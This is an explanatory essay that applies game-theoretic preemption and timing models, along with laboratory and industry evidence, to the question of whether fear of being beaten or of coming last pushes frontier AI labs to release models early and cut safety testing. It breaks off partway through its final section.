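# Do competitive pressures to avoid being last drive early deployment of frontier AI?

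## What does it mean to release an AI system early because of rivals?

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In late 2026 the best known are the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their models write, program, answer questions and operate computers. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from four of these firms in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The lead changes often. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

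The releases also bunch together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of that month. This timing suggests that the labs may be hurrying one another. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

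A lab might hurry a release because the first to release wins customers, or because it fears being the only lab without a new model, even if being first would gain it very little. Distinguishing these motives takes some care, as does defining "early".

### From the end of training to the public release

After training, a lab has a working model but not yet a finished product. Staff test what the model can do, including how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Red teams, professionals who act as attackers, try to make it misbehave, and outside testers may do the same. When they find faults, the lab trains the model further or adds filters that block certain requests and answers. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Employees may already be using the model during this work, which is called internal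 deployment. Release begins when users outside the company get access.

Two AI products can use the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as TecAdmin explains, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to customers it has vetted.

Many labs also use staged access, releasing a model first to a limited group and later to everyone. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Defenders have to fix flaws like these before attackers find them with a similar tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes this problem using game theory. A defender must write and test a patch, while an attacker only needs a working exploit, so giving both sides the same model on the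 same day helps the attacker more. Giving defenders the model first was best for the lab itself in 80 to 95% of the plausible sets of inputs, though those inputs came from a structured polling of language models.

A lab that cuts testing short learns less about whether its system is safe. Real testing is messy, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) illustrates the effect with a simple test that never raises a false alarm and catches an unsafe system with probability β. If the chance that the system is unsafe was λ before the test, a clean result lowers it to λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ). For example, if there is a 20% chance of a fault and the test catches half of all faults, a clean result lowers the risk to about 11%. A lab that skips the test releases its system with the risk still at 20%.

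A lab can rush a release without changing the release date. It may run fewer tests beforehand, or run every test and then open access to everyone sooner than planned.

### Early by which yardstick?

A release is early only relative to some other date, and there are at least three dates to compare it with. The stand-alone date is when the firm would release its system if it had no rivals. The joint-profit benchmark is the set of release dates that would maximise the firms' combined profit. The best date for society also depends on how much users would gain and how much harm the system might do to everyone else.

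Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms that improve their AI systems over time, with the first to release taking 70% of the market. In the paper's numerical example, which uses arbitrary units of time, the competing firms release at 0.38, a lone firm would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. (Releasing at 2.40 would also maximize the two firms' joint profit, because they only divide a fixed market.) Even a monopolist would release too early, at 2.40 instead of 2.64, because some of the harm falls on others. Only the further move from 2.40 to 0.38 is due to the rival. These proportions depend on the example's inputs and don't estimate the real market, but the method of splitting the gap is useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly splits the pressure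 to race into impatience for earlier profits, risk that falls on others, and a part that comes from the contest itself.

The yardsticks can also contradict each other, and three terms from economics help explain how. A game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is the number that represents a party's result, here its expected profit. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, though all the players may dislike the outcome.

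Some made-up numbers illustrate the model of Choi and colleagues. Two firms each either release now or test for one period and then decide whether to release. There are two periods, which count equally. The firms' methods are so similar that their systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 58%. A safe system that has the market to itself earns 100 per period. Releasing an unsafe system costs the firm 100, and the firm then withdraws it. Tests catch a fault 80% of the time, and neither firm shares its result. A firm that releases a safe system before its rival keeps 75% of the market in the second period.

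A firm alone in this market would test first. Releasing now brings it 26 on average (a 42% chance of earning 200, less a 58% chance of losing 100), while testing first brings 30.4. Two firms that cared only about their combined profit would release now. They would still get 26 between them, but only 21.1 if both tested, because a fault gets out whenever either test misses it. Two competing firms would also release now. If both do, each gets 13, and a firm that switched to waiting would get 10.5, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one because a firm also does better by releasing when its rival waits.

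Both firms release early by the stand-alone date but on time by the joint-profit benchmark. Whether they release too early for society depends on the harm. Suppose users gain as much as the firms earn, and an unsafe release does 300 of damage, of which the firm pays 100. Releasing now is then worth −6 to society, and testing first is worth about 21. This is a race to the bottom in which both firms release early, although society, but not the firms, would do better if neither did. Anyone who claims that rivalry made a release "too early" should say which date they mean.

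### Wanting to be first and wanting not to be last

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If they release together, each gets 50. If one releases first, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. The first-mover advantage, measured against releasing together, is 10. The last-place penalty, which is what a firm loses by releasing after its rival instead of with it, is also 10. The two are equal however the market is split, because one firm's gain is the other's loss. An observer of such a market therefore couldn't tell whether a firm released early to gain 10 or to avoid losing 10.

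Adding a third firm changes this. The table shows invented payoffs by order of release in three markets. Each market is worth 90, so three firms that release together get 30 each.

| Market | First | Second | Last | First-mover advantage | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prize for the first | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| A small prize, a heavy penalty | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No prize, a heavy penalty | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

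The last-place penalty is 20 in both of the lower rows, although in the bottom row a firm gains nothing by being first. The bottom row is plausible because the second firm might learn from the first one's mistakes and still release its product before customers have chosen one, while the last firm releases after they have chosen.

Much of the modelling does not allow for a firm that releases early specifically to avoid coming last. When Qi extends the analysis beyond two firms, every firm after the first gets the same share, as in the top row. Coming last is then no worse than coming second, so fear of last place in particular cannot drive early release in that version.

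Economists have tools for the general case. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, study games in which payoffs depend on rank. Their framework covers both preemption games, in which a player does worse as more players move before them, and wars of attrition, in which a player does better. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017), in *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, compare the payoffs of the earliest and latest movers with the average, much as the table does. They find that when the middle ranks have the highest payoffs, many players move at once, in a rush.

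Two firms are enough to separate the motive to be first from the motive to avoid being last, if the market is not fixed. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) describes two shops that hold old stock after the wholesale price has risen. The first to raise its price gives up the margin it earned at the old price, so there is no advantage in going first. The shop that holds out gains the other's customers, but it may run out of stock and lose their goodwill, which is a penalty for going last. Stańczak and Struski note that with two players the second mover is also the last, so it has both an advantage and a penalty.

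Choi and colleagues draw a similar-sounding but different distinction. Their preemption incentive is what a firm gains by releasing early when its rival waits, and their fear-of-missing-out incentive is what it gains by releasing early when its rival also releases early. In the worked example above, these are 4.9 and 2.5. The two terms classify a firm's gain by what its rival does rather than by the firm's rank. In a model with two firms and a fixed second-period market, both incentives depend on the same number, the 75% share, so a large fear-of-missing-out incentive does not prove that there is a separate penalty for being last.

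Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to the prospect of coming first and the threat of coming last. For *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants worked under contracts that rewarded the top performer, punished the bottom one, or did both. People worked harder to avoid last place than to reach the top, and their effort varied least when they were trying to avoid last place. The combined contract drew out the most effort, especially in larger groups. The participants were individuals choosing how hard to work, not when to release a product. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is closer in subject, and its title states its finding. But falling behind in development differs from releasing last, since a lab that is behind on capability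 can still release first.

### What would show that rivals were the cause?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that expectations about competitors may bring deployment forward and sensibly adds that such effects need to be established in each setting. Four kinds of evidence are worth looking for in the case of frontier labs.

The most direct evidence is a reason stated at the time, such as in a memo or message from someone who took part in the decision. Reasons given afterwards are weaker evidence, because people already know how the release went. Even a statement from the time may prove only part of the claim. Qi cites the "Code Red" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared in December 2025 after Google's gains. It shows that OpenAI moved resources in response to a rival's success, but it doesn't show whether a given model then came out sooner than planned.

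When a lab moves a release forward after a rival acts, the change in date comes closest to measuring the effect of competition. The original date roughly indicates when the lab would have released the system without pressure from rivals, though the lab may already have allowed for them when setting it. Labs seldom publish their plans, so the public mostly learns of such changes through leaks.

Early release matters most for safety when a lab cuts its planned tests short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that labs respond to competitors' announcements of breakthroughs with releases of their own, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". That may well be right, but showing that it happens often would require a count of cases. A lab may also have a good reason to shorten its tests. It may have automated part of the work, or the new model may differ little from one it has already examined.

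The last kind of evidence, launches that cluster more than chance allows, is the easiest to collect and probably the weakest. Qi treats the releases of November 2025 as a striking confirmation of the preemption model, with four frontier models "within six days". The dates in the paper do not quite match this, since xAI's Grok 4.1 came out on the 17th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. The model's own example also fits poorly with clustering, because the second firm, once beaten, waits until the stand-alone date of 2.40, long after the first release at 0.38.

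Chance alone produces a good deal of clustering when launches are this frequent. By Amar Ujala's counts, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released 30 models in about 46 weeks. If the dates were random, an OpenAI launch would fall within three days of one of theirs nearly half the time. Labs often launch models in pairs, so there are fewer separate launch days; if there are half as many, the figure drops to a little over a quarter. The same newspaper found 12 launches between 7 October and 18 November, roughly twice the year's average pace, but it chose that window knowing what was in it. Counting minor products also makes clusters easier to find. OpenAI's own list has five product entries between 22 September and 4 November, one of them an image generator, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) includes a smartwatch app in the same round-up as Claude Fable 5.2.

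Clusters beyond chance would still have explanations other than fear:

- Labs share methods and hire each other's staff, so they may reach the same capability at about the same time.
- New computing capacity reaches several of them together. Nvidia, which supplies much of it, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, up 103% on the year, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a weekly newsletter.
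- Conferences and holidays fix some dates in advance. That busy spells came in November both in 2025 and in 2026 fits a seasonal habit at least as well as it fits a scare.
- Financing has a calendar of its own. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and completed its stock-market listing the following week, as FORSMILE reports. A company about to sell shares has reason to show a strong new model even if no rival is stirring. Nothing in that account shows that the listing set the date, but the same is true of the rivals.

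None of these explains very well why a lab would abandon a settled plan days after a competitor's surprise launch. The order of events can also help identify the motive. A lab that speeds up before a rival's expected launch may want to be first or may fear being last. If it speeds up after the rival's release, it can no longer be first and must be trying to limit the harm from being late.

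## How does the threat of being beaten bring an entry forward?

A rival can hurry a firm without having released anything. If the firm expects to lose profit by entering after its rival, it has a reason to enter before the rival is ready, and the rival has the same reason to enter sooner still. In the 1980s, economists worked out how early this pushes firms to enter, mostly by studying firms that had to decide when to install a new technology. One of their less obvious results is that a third competitor can make the first entry later.

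### Two firms and a falling cost

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) considers two firms that learn of a technology that would lower their costs. Installing it may get cheaper over time, so a firm that waits can save money, but it goes without the extra profit in the meantime, and a rival that installs first can profit at its expense. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that even identical and fully informed firms adopt one after another if the technology is worth less the more firms already have it. For a frontier lab, the falling installation cost could stand for any benefit of waiting, such as cheaper computing or fewer faults in the model.

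In Reinganum's model, each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms watch each other and change their plans at any moment, so the threat of being beaten can push a firm to adopt earlier.

Some invented numbers show how. They fit a simple version of the model from Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, in which a firm earns nothing until it enters. Two identical firms can enter a new market. A firm earns 10 a year while it is alone there and 4 a year once both are in. Entering costs 200 at the start, and the cost falls by 20% a year. Money that arrives a year later counts for 10% less. (Both rates apply continuously, and all payoffs below are values as of the start.)

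It is easiest to begin with the second entrant, which has nobody left to fear. By waiting, it saves about 30% of the entry cost per year, because the cost drops by 20% and it also keeps its money for longer, which is worth another 10%. It gives up 4 a year in profit. It should therefore enter when 30% of the cost has come down to 4:

0.3 × 200e^(−0.2t) = 4, which gives t = 5 ln 15 ≈ 13.5 years.

Entry then costs 13.3, and the follower's payoff is 6.9. If 10 replaces 4, the same rule gives a stand-alone date of 9.0 years.

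Now suppose that a firm leads by entering at some date t before 13.5. It earns 10 a year until its rival arrives and 4 a year afterwards, so its payoff is

L(t) = 100(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.354)) + 40e^(−1.354) − 200e^(−0.3t).

| Leader enters at (years) | Entry cost on that date | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| 8.0 | 40.4 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| 7.0 | 49.3 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
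| 6.1 | 58.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 5.0 | 73.6 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

A leader would most like to enter at 9.0 years and earn 11.7. But the other firm, which would otherwise earn 6.9 as the follower, could earn almost 11.7 by entering slightly earlier. The would-be leader anticipates this and moves its own date up. The same thing happens at every date between 9.0 and 6.1 years, because leading still earns more than following. At 6.1 years both earn the same, and before that a firm would rather follow. So one firm enters at 6.1 years, the other enters at 13.5, and each earns 6.9. With identical firms, which one leads is random.

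The threat of being beaten brings the first entry forward by almost three years and lowers the leader's profit from 11.7 to 6.9. The firms' combined profit would be highest, at 27.2, if one firm entered at 9.0 years and the other never entered. The second firm's entry at 13.5 years lowers the total to 18.6, and the race to lead lowers it further to 13.8, about half the maximum.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the leader earns no more than the follower because it enters so early that it loses all of the large advantage it could have gained from being first. A finding that pioneers do no better than later entrants is therefore compatible with a fierce race to be first.

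### The beaten firm has to hold back

If the two firms could commit to entry dates in advance, as in Reinganum's version, the leader would enter at 9.0 years and keep its 11.7. Hoppe's survey of this literature, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), explains that such commitment is equivalent to an infinitely long delay before each firm learns of the other's moves.

In this case, the follower doesn't enter at 8.9 years because its rival will enter at 9.0 regardless. Entering first would give it a few weeks alone in the market and then a shared market for good, which is worth about 2.7, while following is worth 6.9. When firms can react, preemption at 8.9 is worthwhile because the rival then delays its own entry until 13.5, leaving the first firm alone in the market for more than four years.

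That condition looks doubtful for frontier labs. A lab that has already trained and tested a model has paid most of the cost of entry and would save little by waiting. If a rival releases first, the lab will probably still release its own model, perhaps within days, so going first gives the rival very little time alone in the market. This reason for hurrying should be stronger earlier, when a lab's move might still persuade a rival to drop or postpone a project.

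Frontier labs also differ from new entrants because they already sell older models. Fudenberg and Tirole show that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule this out by assuming that a firm's profit before entry does not depend on what its rivals do.

As an example of late adoption, suppose each firm earns 4 a year from an old product. Upgrading costs 200 at the start and gets cheaper as before. If both upgrade, each earns 6 a year. If only one does, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. The firms can both wait until year 17.0, which leaves each 2.4 better off than if neither ever upgraded. A firm upgrading first would do best to move in year 12.4, but the other would follow about a year later. The first firm would then gain only 1.9, less than the 2.4 from waiting, so neither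 has a reason to move early.

Racing is also an equilibrium with the same numbers. If each firm expects the other to upgrade early, one of them upgrades at year 8.7, and both end up 1.5 worse off than if neither had ever upgraded. Whether the firms race or adopt late depends on what they expect of each other. If a firm earned 11 instead of 9 while it was the only one to have upgraded, it would gain 3.0 by upgrading early, and late adoption would no longer be an equilibrium.

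The example suggests that labs could hurry one another even when they would all prefer a slower pace, and that a credible signal of restraint could help. It also shows that restraint is fragile when a new model wins many customers from rivals with only an old one.

### Why a third rival can delay the first entry

*Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) shows that adding competitors beyond two does not bring the first entry forward in a standard Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts. One might expect more competitors to intensify the race to be first.

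The original example shows why. Add a third firm, and let each earn 2 a year once all three are in. Working back from the end as before, the last firm enters at 17.0 years. The other late entrant no longer has the luxury of waiting until 13.5, because a rival could take its place. Competition for second place pulls the second entry forward to 11.2 years. That shortens the time for which the first entrant has the market to itself, so being first is worth less, and the first entry slips from 6.1 years to 7.2. All three firms earn 2.4. (Fudenberg and Tirole found that payoffs need not be equal with more than two firms. They are equal here because of the assumption about profit before entry.)

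Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's 2013 article also shows that every entry except the first comes earlier than would be best for society. This result applies to an ordinary product market and does not account for the harm an unsafe AI release could do to outsiders.

Their 2014 article asks when firms enter together. Changing one number in the example, the profit of each firm when two are in the market, is enough to produce a cluster:

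| Yearly profit per firm with one, two and three firms | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 10, 8, 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 17.0 |

Whether the first two firms enter together depends on how far competition for second place pulls the second entry forward. If the second entry comes after 9.0 years, the stand-alone date of a firm earning 10, another firm will enter before it to have the market to itself for a while. If the second entry comes before 9.0 years, entry is still so expensive that time alone in the market is not worth the extra cost of entering even earlier, so two firms enter at once. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler prove that the same comparison applies for any number of firms and at any point in the sequence except the last entry, and that three or more firms can enter together.

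In the bottom row, having the market alone is worth only 2 a year more than sharing it with one rival, but sharing it with one rival is worth 6 a year more than sharing it with two. The two early firms are in effect hurrying to avoid being third, and neither gains anything from being first. So firms in a standard preemption model can release early to avoid being last, even when their payoffs don't depend directly on rank.

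Two features of the example fit frontier AI poorly, though. The third firm enters more than ten years after the other two, and by waiting it saves so much on the cost of entry that it ends up earning as much as they do. A lab that is late with a new model seldom saves enough to make up for the delay.

The pressure is worse when more firms want to enter than the market has room for. Suppose that three firms face the original profits of 10 and 4, but a third entrant could never make a profit. Two firms enter together at 8.0 years, as soon as the cost has fallen to 40, which is the value on that date of earning 4 a year forever. Their profits only cover the cost of entry, so they gain nothing over the firm that stays out. With only two firms competing for the same market, the second entered at 13.5 years.

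These results add another possible explanation for clusters, because preemption can produce them even when firms don't learn or otherwise benefit from a rival's move. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler mention studies of cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery stores, in which a firm became more likely to adopt once a rival had done so. Those studies attribute this to spillovers between firms or to information passing through customers.

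If preemption did cause a cluster, however, we can infer something about profits from it. In the example, the first two firms enter together only if each earns at least 5.5 a year when they share the market, compared with 10 alone. Likewise, if we already had good reason to believe that preemption caused a cluster of AI releases, we could infer that the second lab's arrival doesn't reduce the first lab's profits very much.

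### What a firm doesn't know about its rival

In the examples so far, each firm knows exactly how much its rival would gain by entering on any date. Frontier labs know much less about each other. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies a race between two firms. Each firm's innovation improves in random steps that only that firm can see, and staying in the race costs money. Either firm can end the race by disclosing its innovation, for example in a patent application, and disclosing first pays more than coming second.

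In the equilibria they examine, a firm discloses once its innovation reaches a certain standard, and that standard falls over time because of what the firm can infer from a rival's silence. If the rival has not disclosed by date t, its innovation must still be below the standard for that date, z(t). For any lower level y, the probability that the rival's innovation is below y is F(t, y)/F(t, z(t)), where F(t, y) is the probability that a firm's innovation would be below y at date t. As t grows, the rival has had more opportunities to improve, so a firm that has heard nothing has more and more reason to think that it is about to be beaten and becomes willing to disclose a weaker innovation.

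Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under certain technical conditions, the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret than when it is public. When progress is public, a firm that sees its rival getting close will enter first. The rival expects this and enters earlier, and so on, much as in the two-firm example. Secrecy interrupts this process because neither firm can tell whether the other is close. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, the secret race still ends sooner than it would if the two firms worked as a team.

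Applied to AI, this result would mean that leaks about a rival's forthcoming model speed up releases. An agreement to share progress reports could do the same, even if its purpose were safety. This is a real drawback of openness, but the result comes from a model of patents and may not carry over to AI. It also describes an average effect, and a lab that learned its rival was a year behind might well delay its release.

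Uncertainty about a rival's abilities can also slow the race. Hoppe describes work by Hendricks in which a firm does not know whether its rival can innovate at all. The first adoption then comes later, and the firms keep some of the profit that Fudenberg and Tirole's firms lose by racing.

A larger prize for being first doesn't always lead to earlier entry. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents can slow disclosure. A stronger patent makes the present innovation more valuable, but it also raises the value of waiting for a better one. The second effect can outweigh the first when research is expensive compared with development.

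*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) looks more directly at how haste affects quality. In its model, researchers have breakthroughs at random moments, keep them secret and decide how long to let them mature. A researcher who is beaten gets nothing. One example is a software company that must choose between launching as early as possible and checking its product for bugs.

The choice of when to release depends on how fast more work adds value and how likely a rival is to release first. Suppose another month of work would make a finished product 5% more valuable. If the chance that a rival releases in that month is 2%, the company should keep working. If it is 8%, the company should release, since the expected loss is larger than the gain. When breakthroughs become more frequent over time, the risk of being beaten rises and researchers spend less time on each idea. Bobtcheff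 and colleagues warn that a rise in the number of patents may reflect this shorter development time rather than better research.

If tools for developing an idea improve quickly enough, however, later work can be better even though researchers spend less time on it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues recount how news of a rival ended Charles Darwin's long wait to publish his theory of natural selection. Darwin wanted to produce a complete account of the theory. In 1856 he learned of a paper by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace on the introduction of new species, and felt torn between completeness and speed. In 1858 he received a parcel from Wallace and realized he had lost his lead. He decided to publish a sketch of "about a dozen pages or so", and members of the Linnean Society heard both men's papers on 1 July. Darwin's own words survive, so this is evidence of motive as well as timing, though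 it is a single case.

### Do people behave this way?

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which people invested at drastically lower values when they faced competition. The working paper of the same title (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) describes the design in detail. The participants were 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each watched a line on a screen that tracked the value of an investment. Five times a second, the value rose or fell by 3%. It tended to rise, but at every step there was a chance that the opportunity would disappear (0.3% in half of the sessions, 0.7% in the others).

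Each student also had a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80 points. A student could press the space bar to invest and collect the current value minus that cost. The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. In the group rounds, only the first to invest earned anything.

In theory, a student with a cost of 60 who plays alone should wait for a value of about 90 or 108, depending on the session. In a group of three, the same student should invest at 67 or a little below. The median investment values came out as follows:

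| | Alone | In groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which waiting was worth less | about 80 | about 66 or 67 |
| Sessions in which waiting was worth more | about 87 | about 66 or 67 |

Competition made students invest much sooner and stop responding to how much waiting was worth. Those who played alone held out for more in the sessions that rewarded patience, but those in groups did not behave significantly differently between the two kinds of session, as the theory predicts. If labs behave the same way, making extra testing time more valuable to a lab might do little to delay a release while the lab still fears being beaten.

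The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time. The students became less patient with experience. At the start of the group rounds they waited for a value 7 or 8 points above their cost, and they cut this margin by 0.1 to 0.2 points per round. They were somewhat hasty even without rivals, since most invested at values well below the best one when they played alone.

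This is good evidence that the threat of preemption makes people move sooner, but weaker evidence about why labs release early. Second and third place both paid nothing, so the experiment can't separate a fear of coming last from a wish to win. Losers also couldn't enter later, whereas a lab that releases second can still sell its model and so has less to lose by waiting than these students did.

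Evidence from real industries is thinner. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than it would otherwise have been. This is consistent with a rival's presence speeding up adoption, but a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a press.

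Karshenas and Stoneman's study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain gives less support to the idea that the threat of being beaten brings adoption forward. A firm's size and expectations affected when it adopted the tools, but there was little sign that the number of earlier adopters or the firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Hoppe concluded in 2002 that empirical work had few explicit links with the models of strategic timing, and called for more studies that test particular models directly.

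## Can fear of coming last cause a rush when coming first is worth little?

In most preemption models, firms hurry because having the market to themselves is valuable. A rush is also possible, but not inevitable, when a lab gains nothing by releasing before its rivals but loses something by releasing after all of them.

### Three labs with nothing to gain by being first

Three labs each have a model that would benefit from a few more months of work. If all three wait, each earns 10. Releasing early costs a lab 2, for example because of faults that more testing would have caught. A lab that waits while both its rivals release early loses 5, perhaps because investors lose confidence in it. One lab's payoffs are then:

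| What its two rivals do | It releases early | It waits |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 8 | 10 |
| One releases early | 8 | 10 |
| Both release early | 8 | 5 |

A lab does best to wait if both rivals wait and to release early if both release early, so all three waiting and all three releasing early are both equilibria. Each lab is 2 worse off when all three release early, and none of them gets anything for being first. In the terms of Choi and colleagues' two-firm model, the preemption incentive here is −2 and the fear-of-missing-out incentive is 3.

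Which equilibrium the labs end up in depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose a lab thinks each rival will release early with probability p, independently of the other. Both will do so with probability p², so waiting is worth 10 − 5p² on average, while releasing early is worth 8. Releasing early is better when 5p² is more than 2, or p is above about 0.63, so a lab that gives each rival a 50% chance of releasing early should wait.

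Suppose this lab learns one rival will definitely release early. Waiting is now worth 10 − 5p, because only the other rival's choice is uncertain, and releasing early is better once p is above 0.4. If p is 0.5, the lab should now release early. One early release can therefore set off the others, even if the lab that moved first lost money by doing so.

This first push could come from a lab that has a finished model and loses nothing by releasing it now, or from one that needs to impress investors. A false rumor would also work if enough people believed it, since a lab acts on what it expects its rivals to do. But the push may not cause a rush, because after one early release the other two labs still earn 10 each if both hold out, and they will hold out if they trust each other enough.

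### How the penalty changes the threshold

The threshold of 0.63 depends on who pays the penalty and where the money goes. The table shows how likely each rival must be to release early before a lab should do the same.

| Penalty for waiting | Threshold with no news | Threshold once one rival is known to go early |
|---|---|---|
| A lab alone in last place loses 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| A lab alone in last place loses 5, and its rivals split it | 0.40 | Releasing early always pays |
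| Any lab slower than any rival loses 5 | 0.23 | Releasing early always pays |
| A lab alone in last place loses 1.5 | Releasing early never pays | Releasing early never pays |

The second row fits a market in which the last lab's customers go to its rivals. A lab that releases early alone still earns only 8, so all three labs can still wait. But once one lab has released early, a second lab earns 10.5 if it does the same while the third waits, and 10 if it waits too.

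In the third row, a lab that waits escapes the penalty only if both rivals also wait, which has probability (1 − p)². Releasing early is therefore the better choice when 5 × (1 − (1 − p)²) is more than 2, or when p is above about 0.23. Even a fairly small chance that each rival will release early is then enough to start a rush.

The effect of adding labs depends on whether labs fear being the very last or being behind anyone at all. With five labs, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.63 to 0.80, because a lab is alone in last place only if all four rivals go early. In the third row, it falls from 0.23 to 0.12, because any one of the four rivals can leave the others behind by going early.

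The last row describes a lab that can follow its rivals within weeks. Even if both rivals are certain to release early, waiting earns it 8.5, compared with 8 for releasing early. The rush disappears because the penalty for being last is now smaller than the loss from haste. For example, a lab that loses 0.5 for each week it is alone in last place should wait if it can follow in less than four weeks.

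A lab can follow this quickly only if its model is nearly ready. If it catches up by dropping its remaining tests, it still rushes, just a little later. A lab can follow quickly without cutting tests when most of them are already done, or when it can finish them before it loses much.

### Fear of a bad place in the order

The three-lab example has only two release dates and a simple penalty. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* allows any payoff for each place in the order and lets players move at any moment. The title refers to radio contests in which only the fifth caller wins a prize.

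The paper also works out a smaller contest with three callers, in which only the second wins. The prize is worth 1, waiting costs 1 per unit of time, and callers can't see whether anyone else has called. In one equilibrium, everyone calls at the start and has a one-in-three chance of winning. In the other, calls come in gradually until each caller has called with probability 1/4, and then everyone left calls at the same time.

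The second rush starts at G = 1/4, where G is the probability that any given player has already called. The chance that exactly one of your two rivals has called is 2G(1 − G), which is highest at G = 1/2. But if everyone left called at that point, each would win only a third of the time, while someone calling just beforehand would win half the time. Players would therefore try to call before the crowd, moving the rush earlier until calling just before it is no better than joining it. At G = 1/4, the chance of winning is 3/8 either way.

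In this contest, waiting only hurts a lab, but in reality a lab that waits may end up with a better model. Anderson and colleagues include this benefit by letting the value of acting rise to a peak and then fall, so the best date to act is at the peak. They define fear as the case where first place is worth more than the average place, and greed as the case where last place is worth more than the average.

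There can be fear even when first place isn't the best place. Suppose the first of three labs to release earns 1.05, the second 1.15 and the third 0.5. The average is 0.9, which is less than the first lab earns, so there is fear, even though a lab would rather be second than first. If the third lab earned 1, the average would rise to about 1.07 and the fear would vanish. The first lab earns 0.15 more than it would if all three released together, but only because last place is so bad.

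Fear of coming last makes it impossible for all the players to wait for the best date. If they all moved on that date, each would be equally likely to get any place and would expect the average payoff. A player who moved slightly earlier would get first place and lose almost nothing in quality. Every player can see this, so they won't all wait.

Players also can't move one at a time from the start. While the product is improving, a player will move now rather than later only if later places are worth less. In this example, second place is worth more than first, so a player thinking of going first would get a better product and a better place by waiting. The players who take the early places therefore have to move together. After this rush, each later place is worth less than the one before it, so the remaining players can move gradually until the best date.

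### How early and how large is the rush?

Park and Smith (2009), in *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, an earlier version of this theory, give an example that can be solved with a little algebra. Let x be a player's place in the order, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. That place pays

v(x) = 4/3 − θ + 2θx − x²,

where θ sets which place is best. The average place always pays 1. A player's total payoff is v(x) multiplied by the value of the product, (t + 1)e^(−t/10), which peaks at 4.07 on date 9.

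When θ = 1/4, first place is worth 1.08, the best place 1.15 and last place 0.58. The last player to move has no reason to go before the best date, so it earns 0.58 × 4.07, or 2.37. The players are identical and must all earn the same in equilibrium, so the others also earn 2.37.

Players in the rush share its places at random, so each expects the average payoff of those places. This average must equal the payoff of the next place after the rush. With these numbers, the two are equal, at 1.13, when 37.5% of the players join the rush. For a player in the rush to earn 2.37, the product must be worth 2.10, which happens at date 1.4. More than a third of the players therefore move at date 1.4, although the best date is 9.

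The table compares this case with two others. The last column shows each player's earnings as a share of what it would earn if everyone moved on the best date.

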